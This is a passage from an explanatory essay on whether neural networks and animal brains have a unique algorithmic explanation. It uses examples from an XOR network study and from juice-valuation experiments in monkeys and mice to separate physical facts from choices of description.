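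Perhaps we don't need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which make the same predictions. Several explanations of a network may serve equally well if we only want to predict or control it, but to know which algorithm it is running, we have to decide what would make one of them correct.

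### Physical facts and choices of description

Some questions about these systems have plain physical answers. We can measure how often a neuron fires when a monkey sees grape juice, or a unit's activation in an XOR network when both inputs are 1. We can also remove a unit or change its activation and see what happens to the output. Two researchers who disagree about which algorithm the network uses should still agree on all of these results.

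Physical facts can also settle some questions of interpretation. The unit with activations of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 is an example. If every later unit responds to 0.5 and 0.9 in the same way, the network uses this unit only to detect whether at least one input is 1, and it makes sense to call it an OR unit. If later units respond differently to all three values, it is more accurate to say that the unit counts how many inputs are 1. "OR" and "AND" are then partial descriptions of a count, and they don't conflict. Some of the 45,543 interpretations may be compatible in this way, although Méloux and colleagues class most of them as incompatible.

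Other questions remain open until we choose between descriptions that imply exactly the same spikes. In the sessions with a wider range of grape offers, we could say that the monkey's neurons represent value on a new scale and that a later step converts it. Or we could say that they represent how good an offer is compared with the others in the session, and that value first appears at the later step.

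The same is true of the mice whose exchange rates became erratic. Kuwabara and colleagues describe this as a change in relative value, but the mice might have valued the juices as before and compared them badly. Recording from the neurons that receive the signals could help if one group carried a steady value for each juice and another made the comparison. If the same neurons did both, we would have to decide which part of their activity to call valuing and which to call comparing.
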